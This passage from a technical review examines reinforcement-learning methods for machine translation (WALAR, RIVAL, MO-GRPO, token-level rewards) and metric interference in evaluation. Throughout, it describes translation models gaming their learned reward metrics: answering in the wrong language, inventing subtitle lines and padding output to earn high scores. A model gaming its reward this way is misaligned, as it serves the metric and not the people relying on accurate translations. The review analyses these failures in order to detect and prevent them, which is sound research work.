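The two xCOMET figures in the second row make sense if the researchers counted wrong-language output as zero and printed the figures on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise they look like errors, because learned metrics usually give fluent text in the wrong language a fairly high score. With wrong-language output counted as zero, a model that always answered in the same one of the seven languages would average about 0.01 when translating from the seven and 0.13 when translating into them, which is further evidence that LLaMAX did this.

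The language check repaired most of this damage. xCOMET rose above its starting level, but spBLEU stayed 3 to 5 points below its own. Adding word alignment then raised spBLEU by 6 to 7 points and lowered xCOMET by about half a point. In the paper's reported scores, the version without word alignment therefore has the higher xCOMET, although the paper describes WALAR as best on both metrics.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU without word alignment to padding. xCOMET evidently did not penalise the problem, which fits that explanation. Average length supports it less well, because LLaMAX's output was longer before training (83 tokens) than after training without word alignment (79), yet had a higher spBLEU score. The original model did pad some translations. In a Chinese–Swahili example about a medical trial, it added a sentence on how scientists could use the comparison. WALAR's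 version left this out and scored 93.8 on xCOMET, compared with 65.5 for the original model's.

The choice of α also depended on which metric the researchers trusted. These are averages on FLORES-101 validation data:

| α | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | 73.6 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 74.0 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.2 | 73.4 | −5.17 |
| 20 | 19.7 | 72.5 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 71.1 | −5.35 |

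They chose α = 20 because it gave the highest spBLEU score, arguing that training was more likely to have inflated the learned metrics. That is a sensible reason to distrust MetricX-24 here. But α = 5 already achieved four fifths of the gain in spBLEU and had the best xCOMET score. Above α = 5, spBLEU rises while xCOMET falls, and only human ratings could settle which metric is right.

All three rewards in the comparison include MetricX-24, so the comparison shows that QE needed the checks but not how much QE added to them. A run with only the language check and word alignment would have shown this, and it might have done surprisingly well given the weight of the alignment score.

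QE may be less informative for languages with few human ratings. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes GRPO training on source text with a reward that combines CometKiwi and LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model that measures similarity in meaning between sentences. The researchers tested the reward on 50 sentences per language, each with six versions ranging from the human reference to nonsense. For Tibetan, Yoruba, Japanese and Chinese, LaBSE alone tracked the order of quality better than CometKiwi alone. They attribute this to CometKiwi's limited training data for such languages, though that explanation is less convincing for Chinese, which is well represented in WMT's ratings. LaBSE also has a weakness as a reward, because a model could get a perfect similarity score by copying the source.

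### How independent the evidence is

These are the main results, averaged over all the directions that each metric could score. NLLB-200-1.3B did not receive this training.

| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX → with WALAR | 17.3 → 19.5 | 65.0 → 71.3 | −7.4 → −5.4 |
| TranslateGemma-4B → with WALAR | 16.0 → 17.0 | 63.2 → 66.1 | −8.3 → −6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B → with WALAR | 13.8 → 14.3 | 54.1 → 57.9 | −11.8 → −10.4 |
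| NLLB-200-1.3B | 24.3 | 71.2 | −4.8 |

MetricX-24 was the reward, so its rise is not evidence of better translation. xCOMET is only a partial check because it was trained on many of the same human ratings as MetricX-24. The size of the xCOMET gain is also uncertain. LLaMAX's starting average is 65.0 in the main results, but the two starting figures in the reward comparison average 67.6. The scores after training are the same in both places, so the gain is either 6.4 or 3.7 points.

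spBLEU is more independent. It had no part in the reward, but Liu and colleagues used it to choose α and to decide which translation directions to include in training. Both choices required references, so the method did not rely entirely on source text. The second choice mattered little, as spBLEU fell by less than half a point when they trained on all directions. The share of output in the right language also rose, but the reward checked for that directly.

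Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash score the translations from 0 to 100 against a human reference, using the bands of the ESA scheme. LLaMAX's average rose from 57.25 to 67.03, just above the level that the scheme describes as good. These scores are the strongest automatic evidence in the study, because Gemini had no role in training and was told the target language, so it could penalise the failures that MetricX-24 had rewarded. It could still overrate some translations that contain fluent additions, as Gemini-2.5-Flash's preference for longer translations suggests.

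Native speakers also compared translations from LLaMAX before and after WALAR, in random order:

| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Raters preferred the trained model in two very different translation directions, including one into a language with relatively little training data. This is good evidence that WALAR improves LLaMAX. It does not show whether the word alignment contributed to the improvement, because the raters did not see output from the version with only the language check.

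The gains also extended to target languages absent from the training data, as they had with DQO. Reinforcement learning on source text narrowed the gap to NLLB, which was trained on translations. But NLLB still had better spBLEU and MetricX-24 scores than any of the trained models, with roughly a sixth of LLaMAX's parameters.

Other developers have changed the evaluator instead of adding checks to it. Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO training in which a language model scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately. These scores, each with its own weight, replace a single overall rating.

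### A QE reward for idioms

In other GRPO experiments, a plain QE reward apparently did no harm. In *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats*, Agarwal, He and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, to translate Chinese and Hindi idioms into English. They used 1,000 Chinese and 800 Hindi idioms, with four outputs per idiom. In the simplest version, the reward was CometKiwi's score for the idiom and its translation.

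They report that translation of idioms improved by 13.67 points on average and translation of ordinary sentences by 8.39. Each figure is an average over five measures, two of which, CometKiwi and COMET-22, also served as rewards. The other three compare the output with a reference. ROUGE counts shared words, an embedding model measures similarity in meaning, and a language-model judge gives a grade from 1 to 5, which the researchers multiplied by 20. Averaging the published scores for both models and both languages gives these results for idioms with CometKiwi as the reward:

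| Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (the reward) | 42.6 | 59.1 | 16.5 |
| COMET-22 | 43.4 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Embedding similarity | 47.4 | 60.3 | 12.9 |
| Language-model judge | 34.6 | 46.4 | 11.8 |
| ROUGE | 6.3 | 8.9 | 2.6 |

The overall gain is 10.7 points. Across all four rewards that Agarwal and colleagues tested, their formula gives 10.6 points for idioms rather than 13.67, and 7.4 for ordinary sentences rather than 8.39. CometKiwi scores rose the most, as expected. Scores on the three measures never used as rewards also rose, by about 9 points on average, so the models did more than learn to exploit CometKiwi.

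It is less clear that the models learned much about idioms. Qwen and Llama were both base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and often fail to return a clean translation. On ordinary Chinese sentences, a prompt that led Qwen through several steps raised its COMET-22 score from 58.7 to 73.1 without any training, while GRPO with CometKiwi reached only 62.9. The same prompt also outperformed GRPO on Chinese idioms with Qwen, though prompting was much less successful with Llama. Part of the gain from GRPO may therefore come from getting the models to do the task properly.

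Another version of the reward was higher when CometKiwi rated the translation as *unlike* the literal English meaning of the idiom. This reward does not penalise an English sentence unrelated to the idiom, and CometKiwi was never trained to compare two English texts. Yet the models improved almost as much as with the ordinary QE reward, which also suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on CometKiwi recognising good translations of idioms.

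A later audit gives more reason to doubt that it can. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) collected English sentences with idioms and paired each with a literal and an idiomatic translation in nine languages. For "That name doesn't ring a bell", the idiomatic Spanish version is "Ese nombre no me suena", while the literal one is about an actual bell. CometKiwi scored the literal versions higher on average in all nine languages, by margins from 6.5% for Chinese to 45% for Greek. The two larger versions of MetricX-24 rated the idiomatic translations better in all nine, but the smallest rated the literal ones better in seven.

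Marmonier and colleagues tested only translation from English, so the bias may be weaker in the GRPO experiments, which translated into English. These experiments also had only one target language, which made the failure that ruined LLaMAX less likely. If the models had started copying the Chinese or Hindi, their outputs would have become less similar to the English references. However, the experiments included no human evaluation to show whether the models now convey what the idioms mean.

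WALAR could favour literal translations even with a QE model that handles idioms well. The literal Spanish translation, "Ese nombre no toca una campana", matches the English word for word, so its F1 could be 1. If the aligner matches only the first three words of the idiomatic "Ese nombre no me suena", its F1 is 0.55. With α at 20, the idiomatic version gets about 9 fewer points for alignment than the literal one, so MetricX-24 would have to score it more than 9 points higher to compensate.

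## Retraining the reward model and combining several rewards

The two checks in *Mending the Holes* address faults the researchers had already noticed, and leave the QE model unchanged. Another approach is to keep retraining the reward model on the translator's latest output, so that it can learn to penalise new faults as they appear. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this on video subtitles in *RIVAL*, after ordinary training had taught their translator to invent lines.

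### Invented lines in subtitles

Most of the researchers work at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and wanted to translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. They produced the Chinese text by speech recognition and had no human translations of it, so they used translations by GPT-4o and by Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they planned to train. They then built a reward model from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the same kind of pairwise loss as ReMedy, here called L_rank. Nobody rated the translations, so GPT-4o's always counted as the "strong" one, y_s, and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat's as the "weak" one.

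The reward model preferred GPT-4o's translation in 99.5% of pairs, which Li and colleagues attribute to how uniform the data were. That figure is worryingly high, because Qwen must sometimes have translated a line as well as GPT-4o did, and a model judging only quality would have disagreed with the labels more often. The reward model had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise each system's habits.

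Li and colleagues then trained Qwen against this fixed reward model with GRPO. The reward rose steadily and the translations kept a normal length, but they were worse than those of a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations. In one example, a speaker remarks that someone's flexibility is "still OK". The trained model translated the remark and added "It's ok! It's great!", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. The reward model scored this translation favourably.

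To find the cause, the researchers tracked how far Qwen's translations scored below GPT-4o's during training. The gap kept shrinking when the reward model did the scoring, but with GPT-4o as the judge, it shrank at first and then widened again. The researchers attribute this to distributional shift. The reward model's training data included weak translations only from the original Qwen, and Qwen's output changed as training went on. Because the data had no examples of Qwen adding cheerful remarks, the reward model had no basis for learning that they are wrong.

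### Taking turns

RIVAL treats training as a contest between the reward model r and the translator π:

min over r, max over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − E[ r(x, y_s) ]

In the first average, y is a translation by π. The reward model tries to score the translator's output as far below the strong translations as it can, while the translator tries to raise its own score. Generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network that tries to spot its fakes, work in a similar way. Each round of RIVAL has five steps:

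1. Translate the source texts with the current translator and pair each result with the strong translation.
2. Drop pairs in which the two translations are nearly the same.
3. Train the reward model on the remaining pairs with L_rank, keeping the translator fixed.
4. Train the translator with GRPO to maximise E[ r(x, y) ], keeping the reward model fixed.
5. Start again with the new translator, and mix in some of its translations from earlier rounds.

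If the translator starts inventing lines during one round, the next reward model is trained with those lines labelled as weak. Step 5 includes old translations so that the reward model can still detect earlier faults. As described, step 4 also limits the KL divergence from the starting model, but the researchers set the KL coefficient to zero in the experiments, so only GRPO's clipping restrained the translator.

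The reward model takes only the source and one translation as input, as a QE model does. It still depends on references indirectly, because training it requires a strong translation of every source text. These translations came from GPT-4o for subtitles and from existing parallel text for a second set of experiments on WMT data.

### Three rounds of training

GPT-4o graded the subtitle translations from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and consistency of style.

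| Model | Accuracy | Average of the four grades | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 2.52 | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 2.69 | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.28 | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.06 | 3.53 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.99 | 4.00 | 66.8 |

Round 1 is much like ordinary training, because the reward model has seen only the original Qwen's output. This round did worse than fine-tuning. Updating the reward model made round 2 clearly better than both round 1 and fine-tuning. In round 3, the grades given by GPT-4o fell while the CometKiwi score rose slightly, so retraining had not permanently removed the problem. The reward model is still fixed within each round, so the translator can still learn to exploit its weaknesses.

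The grades are also a poor test of whether RIVAL stopped the invented additions. GPT-4o compared each translation with a translation of its own, and was instructed not to deduct accuracy points for additions that make logical sense. An invention such as "It's ok! It's great!" might well pass under that rule. Three human annotators gave average scores close to GPT-4o's, which supports the grades in general but not on this point.

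Li and colleagues blame the decline in round 3 on the huge number of possible translations, which a purely relative reward does little to narrow down. Their answer was a second output, or "head", on the reward model that predicts a translation's BLEU score against the strong translation. During training of the reward model, the loss becomes

L = L_rank + |predicted BLEU − actual BLEU|

(The paper prints the second term as a difference between the two translations' BLEU scores, but in its examples the head predicts BLEU for each translation.) The translator can then be trained on texts without references, whereas the BLEU reward in *Translation with Thought* needs them. The researchers also hope a learned prediction is less sensitive to errors in individual references.

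They tested this version only on the WMT data, so it is not known whether it would have prevented the decline on subtitles.

| Model | English–Chinese BLEU | CometKiwi | Chinese–English BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 65.4 | 25.6 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the strong translations | 38.8 | 71.4 | 32.2 | 71.9 |
| Ranking only, round 1 | 33.3 | 69.6 | 28.3 | 69.9 |
| Ranking only, round 3 | 30.1 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
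| Ranking and BLEU, round 1 | 34.8 | 69.1 | 29.5 | 70.2 |
| Ranking and BLEU, round 3 | 39.4 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 73.6 |

With ranking alone, BLEU fell from round to round while CometKiwi rose, but both rose once the BLEU head was added. The gain in BLEU is unsurprising, since the reward now included a prediction of it. The CometKiwi result is better evidence that the head helped, because CometKiwi was never part of the reward and still ended slightly higher with the head than without it. No humans rated these translations.

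The head predicted BLEU much less accurately when trained on squared error instead of absolute error. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error rose from 0.19 to 0.93. In one example, it predicted 1.94 and 1.91 for translations whose true scores were 1 and 0.64. Its accuracy at ranking pairs also fell, from 99.5% to 97.0%.

Unlike DQO and WALAR, RIVAL did not help languages outside the training data. After three rounds with both heads, English–German BLEU fell from 27.2 to 25.3 and CometKiwi from 71.5 to 68.7. Fine-tuning caused larger drops, to 22.2 and 67.9.

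Retraining updates an outdated reward model, but it does not change what the model is trained to recognise. In the subtitle experiments, the translator's reward depends on how closely its output resembles GPT-4o's, including any mistakes GPT-4o makes consistently. If the translator's output became indistinguishable from GPT-4o's, the reward model could not improve it any further. Each round also takes a lot of compute, because it retrains a 72-billion-parameter model.

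### When one reward drowns out another

Li and colleagues do not explain how GRPO combined the two heads' outputs into one reward. The choice matters because simply adding rewards on different scales can give them very unequal effects. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by training small language models to produce translations that were both accurate and easy to read.

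They measured accuracy with BLEURT, so these experiments did need references. For readability, they used jReadability in Japanese and TRank in Chinese. TRank is a multilingual model built to estimate how hard Wikipedia articles are to read, and they reversed the sign of its score so that easier text earned a higher reward. Neither readability score uses the source text.

On the WMT24 data, BLEURT scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 within each type of text, while TRank's was usually about 1. The following example uses invented scores with a similar spread for four outputs that should be in Chinese. "Summed first" is ordinary GRPO, which adds the rewards before computing the advantage.

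| Output | BLEURT | Readability | Sum | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Chinese | 0.78 | 2.6 | 3.38 | −0.26 | +0.65 |
| Slightly freer, simpler Chinese | 0.72 | 3.0 | 3.72 | +0.32 | +0.64 |
| Convoluted Chinese | 0.70 | 2.0 | 2.70 | −1.42 | −1.09 |
| Simple English | 0.52 | 3.8 | 4.32 | +1.35 | −0.20 |

The English output scores far lower on BLEURT than the others, but the widest gap in BLEURT is only 0.26 points, compared with 1.8 for readability. The sum therefore ranks the outputs exactly as readability does, so GRPO makes the English text more probable and the most accurate translation less probable.

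MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO) computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds those instead:

A = Σₖ ( Rₖ − mean(Rₖ) ) / std(Rₖ)

For the English output, BLEURT contributes −1.65 and readability +1.45, which gives −0.20. The accurate translation now has the highest advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues also derive how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage in a large group. When the rewards are uncorrelated, ordinary GRPO gives a correlation of σₖ/σ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k and σ is that of the sum. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for BLEURT and 1 for readability, the correlations are about 0.10 and 0.995. MO-GRPO gives each of K rewards a correlation of 1/√K, which is 0.71 for both rewards here. Multiplying a reward by a constant no longer changes anything, so a developer doesn't have to find a suitable scale by trial and error.

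### Chinese translations that were not in Chinese

The English output in the example is realistic. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained for English–Japanese translation with ordinary GRPO, answered one sentence about working from home with an English paraphrase. The paraphrase scored 0.99 on jReadability, because English text contains no difficult Japanese words, and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. A Japanese translation by the MO-GRPO model scored 0.40 on jReadability and 0.69 on BLEURT, so the English text had the higher sum.

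The same thing happened in English–Chinese. The table shows how often Llama's output was not in Chinese and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original. The penalty assigns a TRank score of 10, far worse than ordinary text receives, to any output that a language detector does not identify as Chinese.

| Method | Not in Chinese | Preferred to original | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred to original, with penalty |
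|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7% | – | 14.7% | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Dr. GRPO is a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. This changes the size of all advantages in a group but not the balance between the two rewards, so it did not help here.

MO-GRPO prevented most of the damage without any rule about language, which is useful when nobody has foreseen the fault. Once the researchers added the penalty, ordinary GRPO did almost as well, and the remaining difference, 74.0% against 71.5%, may be due to chance on a test set of this size. A language check is simpler and removed more of the wrong-language output than separate normalisation alone.

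The judge's results for English–Japanese with Qwen2.5-3B are hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini preferred the MO-GRPO model to the original model 88.8% of the time, although BLEURT did not change and jReadability rose by only 0.01. The judge was therefore responding to something that the two rewards barely measured. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation.

Normalising each reward separately corrects an accidental imbalance between rewards, but it does not fix a reward that is itself wrong. With a single reward, it is the same as GRPO. It can even give a bad reward more influence, because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation magnifies small differences in it. In another test, the researchers fixed the means and standard deviations in advance from older WMT data. This also prevented the hacking, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating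 it for every group. The drawback of fixed values is that typical scores vary with the kind of text.

### Deciding which reward matters more

Equal influence isn't always what a developer wants, since an accurate translation that is hard to read is usually better than a readable one that is wrong. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, also normalise each reward separately, and then rescale the total across the whole batch. They found that adjusting the weights may not be enough when one goal is much easier than another, because the model tends to pursue the easy one anyway. Their solution is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

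r_easy counts only if r_hard ≥ t, and is otherwise 0

With BLEURT as the hard reward and a threshold t of 0.6, Llama's English paraphrase would have received no readability reward. The NVIDIA experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming, so how well this works for translation is untested.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward and changes only the number that GRPO divides by, replacing the covariances between rewards with correlations. On four programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51.5% of problems on average, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. But all outputs in a group share the same divisor, so their order stays the same, and in the example with four outputs the English text would still have the highest advantage. The method suits developers who have already chosen good weights, as Hu and colleagues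 had, but not those whose rewards are on badly matched scales.

### Rewards for individual words

Like ordinary GRPO, all these methods give every token in a translation the same advantage, even if only one word is wrong. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding each word separately. Miguel Moura Ramos also led the earlier study that used COMET-QE for filtering, PPO and reranking.

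The rewards come from xCOMET's error spans, which it labels minor, major or critical. A fixed table, the severity map, turns each label into a number:

| | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Map based on MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 |

Suppose xCOMET marks "Sunday" as a major error in "The committee rejected the proposal on Sunday." Under the researchers' map, "Sunday" gets 2 and each of the other words gets 8. If an error span covers several words, they all get the same reward. If the translation model splits "Sunday" into two tokens, both get 2, so the two models don't need to divide words the same way. PPO then computes an advantage for each token instead of one for the whole sentence.

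xCOMET can work without a reference, but the training objective in the 2024 preprint lists the reference among the reward's inputs, and all the training data were parallel text. The results are therefore not clear evidence about rewards from source text alone. In this table, all models translate from English into German, and both kinds of reward come from xCOMET.

| Model and test set | Measure | Fine-tuning only | One reward per sentence | One reward per token |
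|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, WMT18 | COMET-22 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| | BLEURT | 76.4 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| | BLEU | 43.1 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| TowerInstruct, WMT24 | COMET-22 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| | BLEURT | 69.2 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| | BLEU | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.9 |

Human ratings support only part of this. Two professional translators scored 200 of the WMT18 segments from 0 to 100. One gave token-level training 66.9 and sentence-level training 66.8, while the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. Their scores therefore did not reflect the gain of about one point on COMET-22 and BLEURT. On WMT24, where many texts are longer, token-level training scored 82.6, which was 2.3 points higher than sentence-level training, and the advantage was greatest for the longest texts. That makes sense, because a single score gives less information about where the errors are in a longer text.

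The gain also depends heavily on the severity map. For English–French, fine-tuning alone reached 86.0 on COMET-22. Token-level training raised this to 87.2 with Ramos and colleagues' own map, but left it at 86.0 with the MQM map. They attribute the difference to their map's smoother steps between severity levels. Another possible reason is that their map has only positive values, so each additional word increases the total reward, even a word in a critical error. They say that PPO's clipping limits any bias towards length. A reversed map with only negative values (−1, −2, −4 and −8) has equally smooth steps but reached only 85.9, so the sign may matter too.

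After token-level training with xCOMET, chrF fell by more than 6 points for translation both into and out of French, while BLEU rose. The researchers suggest that training favoured tokens over characters, but chrF did not fall in this way for German, so the result remains unexplained.

Token-level rewards can correct only the errors that xCOMET detects. If it overlooks a wrong date, as CometKiwi often nearly does, the date gets the full 8 points. Missing content is harder to correct, because a translation that leaves out half the source may contain no wrong words for xCOMET to mark.

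## Evaluating a system with the metric that shaped it

Ramos and colleagues' token-level rewards from xCOMET led to higher COMET-22 and BLEURT scores on WMT18 than sentence-level rewards did, but not to higher human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for shaping and judging a system with the same metric or related ones.

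A metric M normally gives a translation the score M(x, h(x), r), where h(x) is the system's translation of source x and r is the reference. Interference occurs when the system's output depends on a metric M′:

q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

A metric used to shape a system can interfere with its evaluation if it is also the evaluation metric or tends to make the same errors. In direct interference, the metric chooses among finished translations at test time, as in QE and MBR decoding. In indirect interference, it affects the model's weights because developers use it to filter training data, rank preference pairs or provide a reward.

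Pombal and colleagues tested one case of indirect interference, data filtering, and one of direct interference, MBR decoding. They expect direct interference to distort evaluation more. They class preference training as indirect but leave testing it to future work, partly because too few human ratings exist. The filtering results are a poor guide to reinforcement learning, because there the policy can adapt to the metric's faults.

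### Filtering with three QE models

For the filtering experiment, the researchers trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, each on a set of 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They drew one set at random. For each of the other three, they took the examples that one metric (CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX) scored highest without a reference. Any two sets had at most 3% of their combined examples in common. The table gives the results for English–Chinese.

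| Training data chosen | CometKiwi | xCOMET, QE version | MetricX, QE version (lower is better) | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 76.8 | 24.4 |
| With CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 79.3 | 26.6 |
| With xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 77.5 | 26.1 |
| With MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 78.7 | 24.0 |

Each of the three QE models gives its highest score to the system trained on the data that model selected. Filtering does better than random selection on nearly all the scores, but they can't show which filter is best.

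The other language directions show less of this pattern. The data chosen with CometKiwi gave the best result on all nine metrics, including xCOMET and MetricX, for German–English and Chinese–English, and on eight of the nine for English–German. The clearest warning there is that filtering with xCOMET raised the xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0 but lowered CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6. A developer who used xCOMET for both filtering and evaluation would have seen only the improvement.

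### Decoding with COMET-22

For the decoding experiment, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and applied MBR decoding with different metrics. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Method | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| MBR decoding with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
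| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |
| MBR decoding with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 |

Kocmi and colleagues estimate that human raters would agree with a COMET-22 gain of this size more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high under interference. English–Chinese is also their most extreme case. MBR decoding with COMET-22 lowered chrF by 3.5 points there, compared with 0.9 to 1.3 points in the other three directions.

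Language-model judges have the same problem. For Chinese–English, MBR decoding with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the score from that judge from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET-22 fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

### What happens in individual segments

To see where the disagreement comes from, the researchers compared two ways of improving on Tower-v2-7B's greedy translations. One used the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, also with greedy decoding, so no metric selected the translations. The other used MBR decoding with COMET-22.

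With the larger model, COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction in more than 70% of segments. With MBR decoding, they agreed in about 63% of segments and disagreed in about 33%, with many more segments where COMET-22 rose and chrF fell. The conflict between the averages therefore comes from a minority of segments. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET-22 rose by almost 2 points on average.

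That rise could be a real improvement that chrF missed. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that lexical metrics may be biased against translations chosen with a learned metric, so they repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT24 English–Chinese. They compared Tower-v2-70B, which used MBR decoding with COMET-22, against four systems that had not used COMET, then compared GPT-4 against the same four.

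COMET-22's relationship with human scores was distorted for Tower in much the same way as its relationship with chrF. The comparison with human scores is better evidence of inflated COMET-22 scores because it doesn't depend on chrF. However, it still compares one system with interference to one without, and Tower and GPT-4 differ in much more than how they choose their output.

### Why a second learned metric is not enough

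A common precaution is to optimise one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the two make different errors. Suppose selection raises a system's score on the first metric by 3 points, of which 1 reflects better quality and 2 are error. If the second metric's errors vary as much as the first's and correlate with them at 0.6, the system's score on the second metric will rise by an expected 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.2 points. A developer would probably take that as confirmation, although the real gain is less than half as large.

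When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, COMET-22 scores were also inflated relative to chrF, though less than when they selected with COMET-22. This inflation isn't always visible in the average scores. Selecting with BLEURT slightly lowered COMET-22 scores for English–Chinese, but BLEURT and COMET-22 scores both rose in the other three directions.

The correlation between two metrics on ordinary translations is not a reliable test of their independence either. COMET-22 correlates at 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.69 with the reference-based version of MetricX and 0.67 with chrF. Although the last two figures are almost equal, selecting translations with COMET-22 improved MetricX scores and lowered chrF scores. Two metrics can correlate because both track quality or because they share errors, and only human ratings can distinguish these causes.

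Tan and colleagues took more precautions in their selection experiments. They used CometKiwi only to choose translations, evaluated with six other metrics and added human ratings. Of the six, only the lexical metrics detected the switch to Chinese in English–Icelandic, but they were misleading elsewhere. Smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU and chrF++ averaged over the high-resource language pairs, although human raters of the English–Japanese translations often scored a smaller model with selection above a larger one without it.

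### MINTAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose to correct the interfering metric with a regression they call MINTAdjust. It predicts a translation's COMET-22 score from its scores on four other metrics:

adjusted COMET-22 = f(chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX)

The function f is a random forest that averages the predictions of 1,000 shallow decision trees. The researchers trained it on Tower-v2's greedy translations, which no metric had selected, so it learned which COMET-22 score usually goes with a given combination of scores on the other four metrics. Suppose a translation chosen by MBR decoding scores 92 on COMET-22, but greedy translations with similar scores on the other metrics average 88. MINTAdjust, which needs no human ratings, then replaces the 92 with about 88.

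They tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT24, where Tower-v2 had used MBR decoding with COMET-22. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for comparisons between Tower and other systems.

| Evaluator | All systems | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only |
|---|---|---|
| MINTAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET-22 | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
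| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

COMET-22 ranked the systems more accurately than any of the other metrics, even though it was used to choose Tower's output. The correction barely changed agreement across all systems and raised it by 0.007 against the strongest ones. About 60% of that gain comes from Japanese–Chinese, where agreement rose only from 0.22 to 0.27, so the adjusted scores were still wrong in most comparisons.

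A version that used only reference-based metrics and was trained on the output of all the other systems reached 0.866 across all systems. Rescaling and averaging the same kind of metrics reached 0.846, so the choice of metrics accounts for much of the improvement. The researchers also compared these versions on the test data, so the best result is somewhat optimistic.

A more basic limit of MINTAdjust is that selection also inflates its inputs. In the English–Icelandic case, the predicted COMET-22 score would probably have risen along with the other learned metrics. A developer also has to know which metric interfered and have comparable translations which that metric did not influence.

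### TranslateGemma

Google used MetricX-24 both to train TranslateGemma and to evaluate it. According to *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026), the developers used the metric's QE version to choose source sentences and to pick the best of 128 translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash for each one. They also used it as one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. In the evaluation, MetricX-24 was the main automatic measure, alongside COMET-22, which the report presents as a metric that training did not optimise.

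The automatic scores here are averages over 55 language pairs. The human MQM penalties are averages of the published figures for ten pairs, and lower is better.

| Model | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | COMET-22 | Human MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.43 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.94 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.85 |

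The larger TranslateGemma improved on Gemma 3, the model it came from. Human raters gave it a lower penalty in seven of ten language pairs and about the same penalty in the two with German as the target. For Japanese–English, the penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the model mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds. MetricX-24 had shown gains in all 55 pairs, including English–German, where its score fell from 1.63 to 1.19 but human raters found no improvement.

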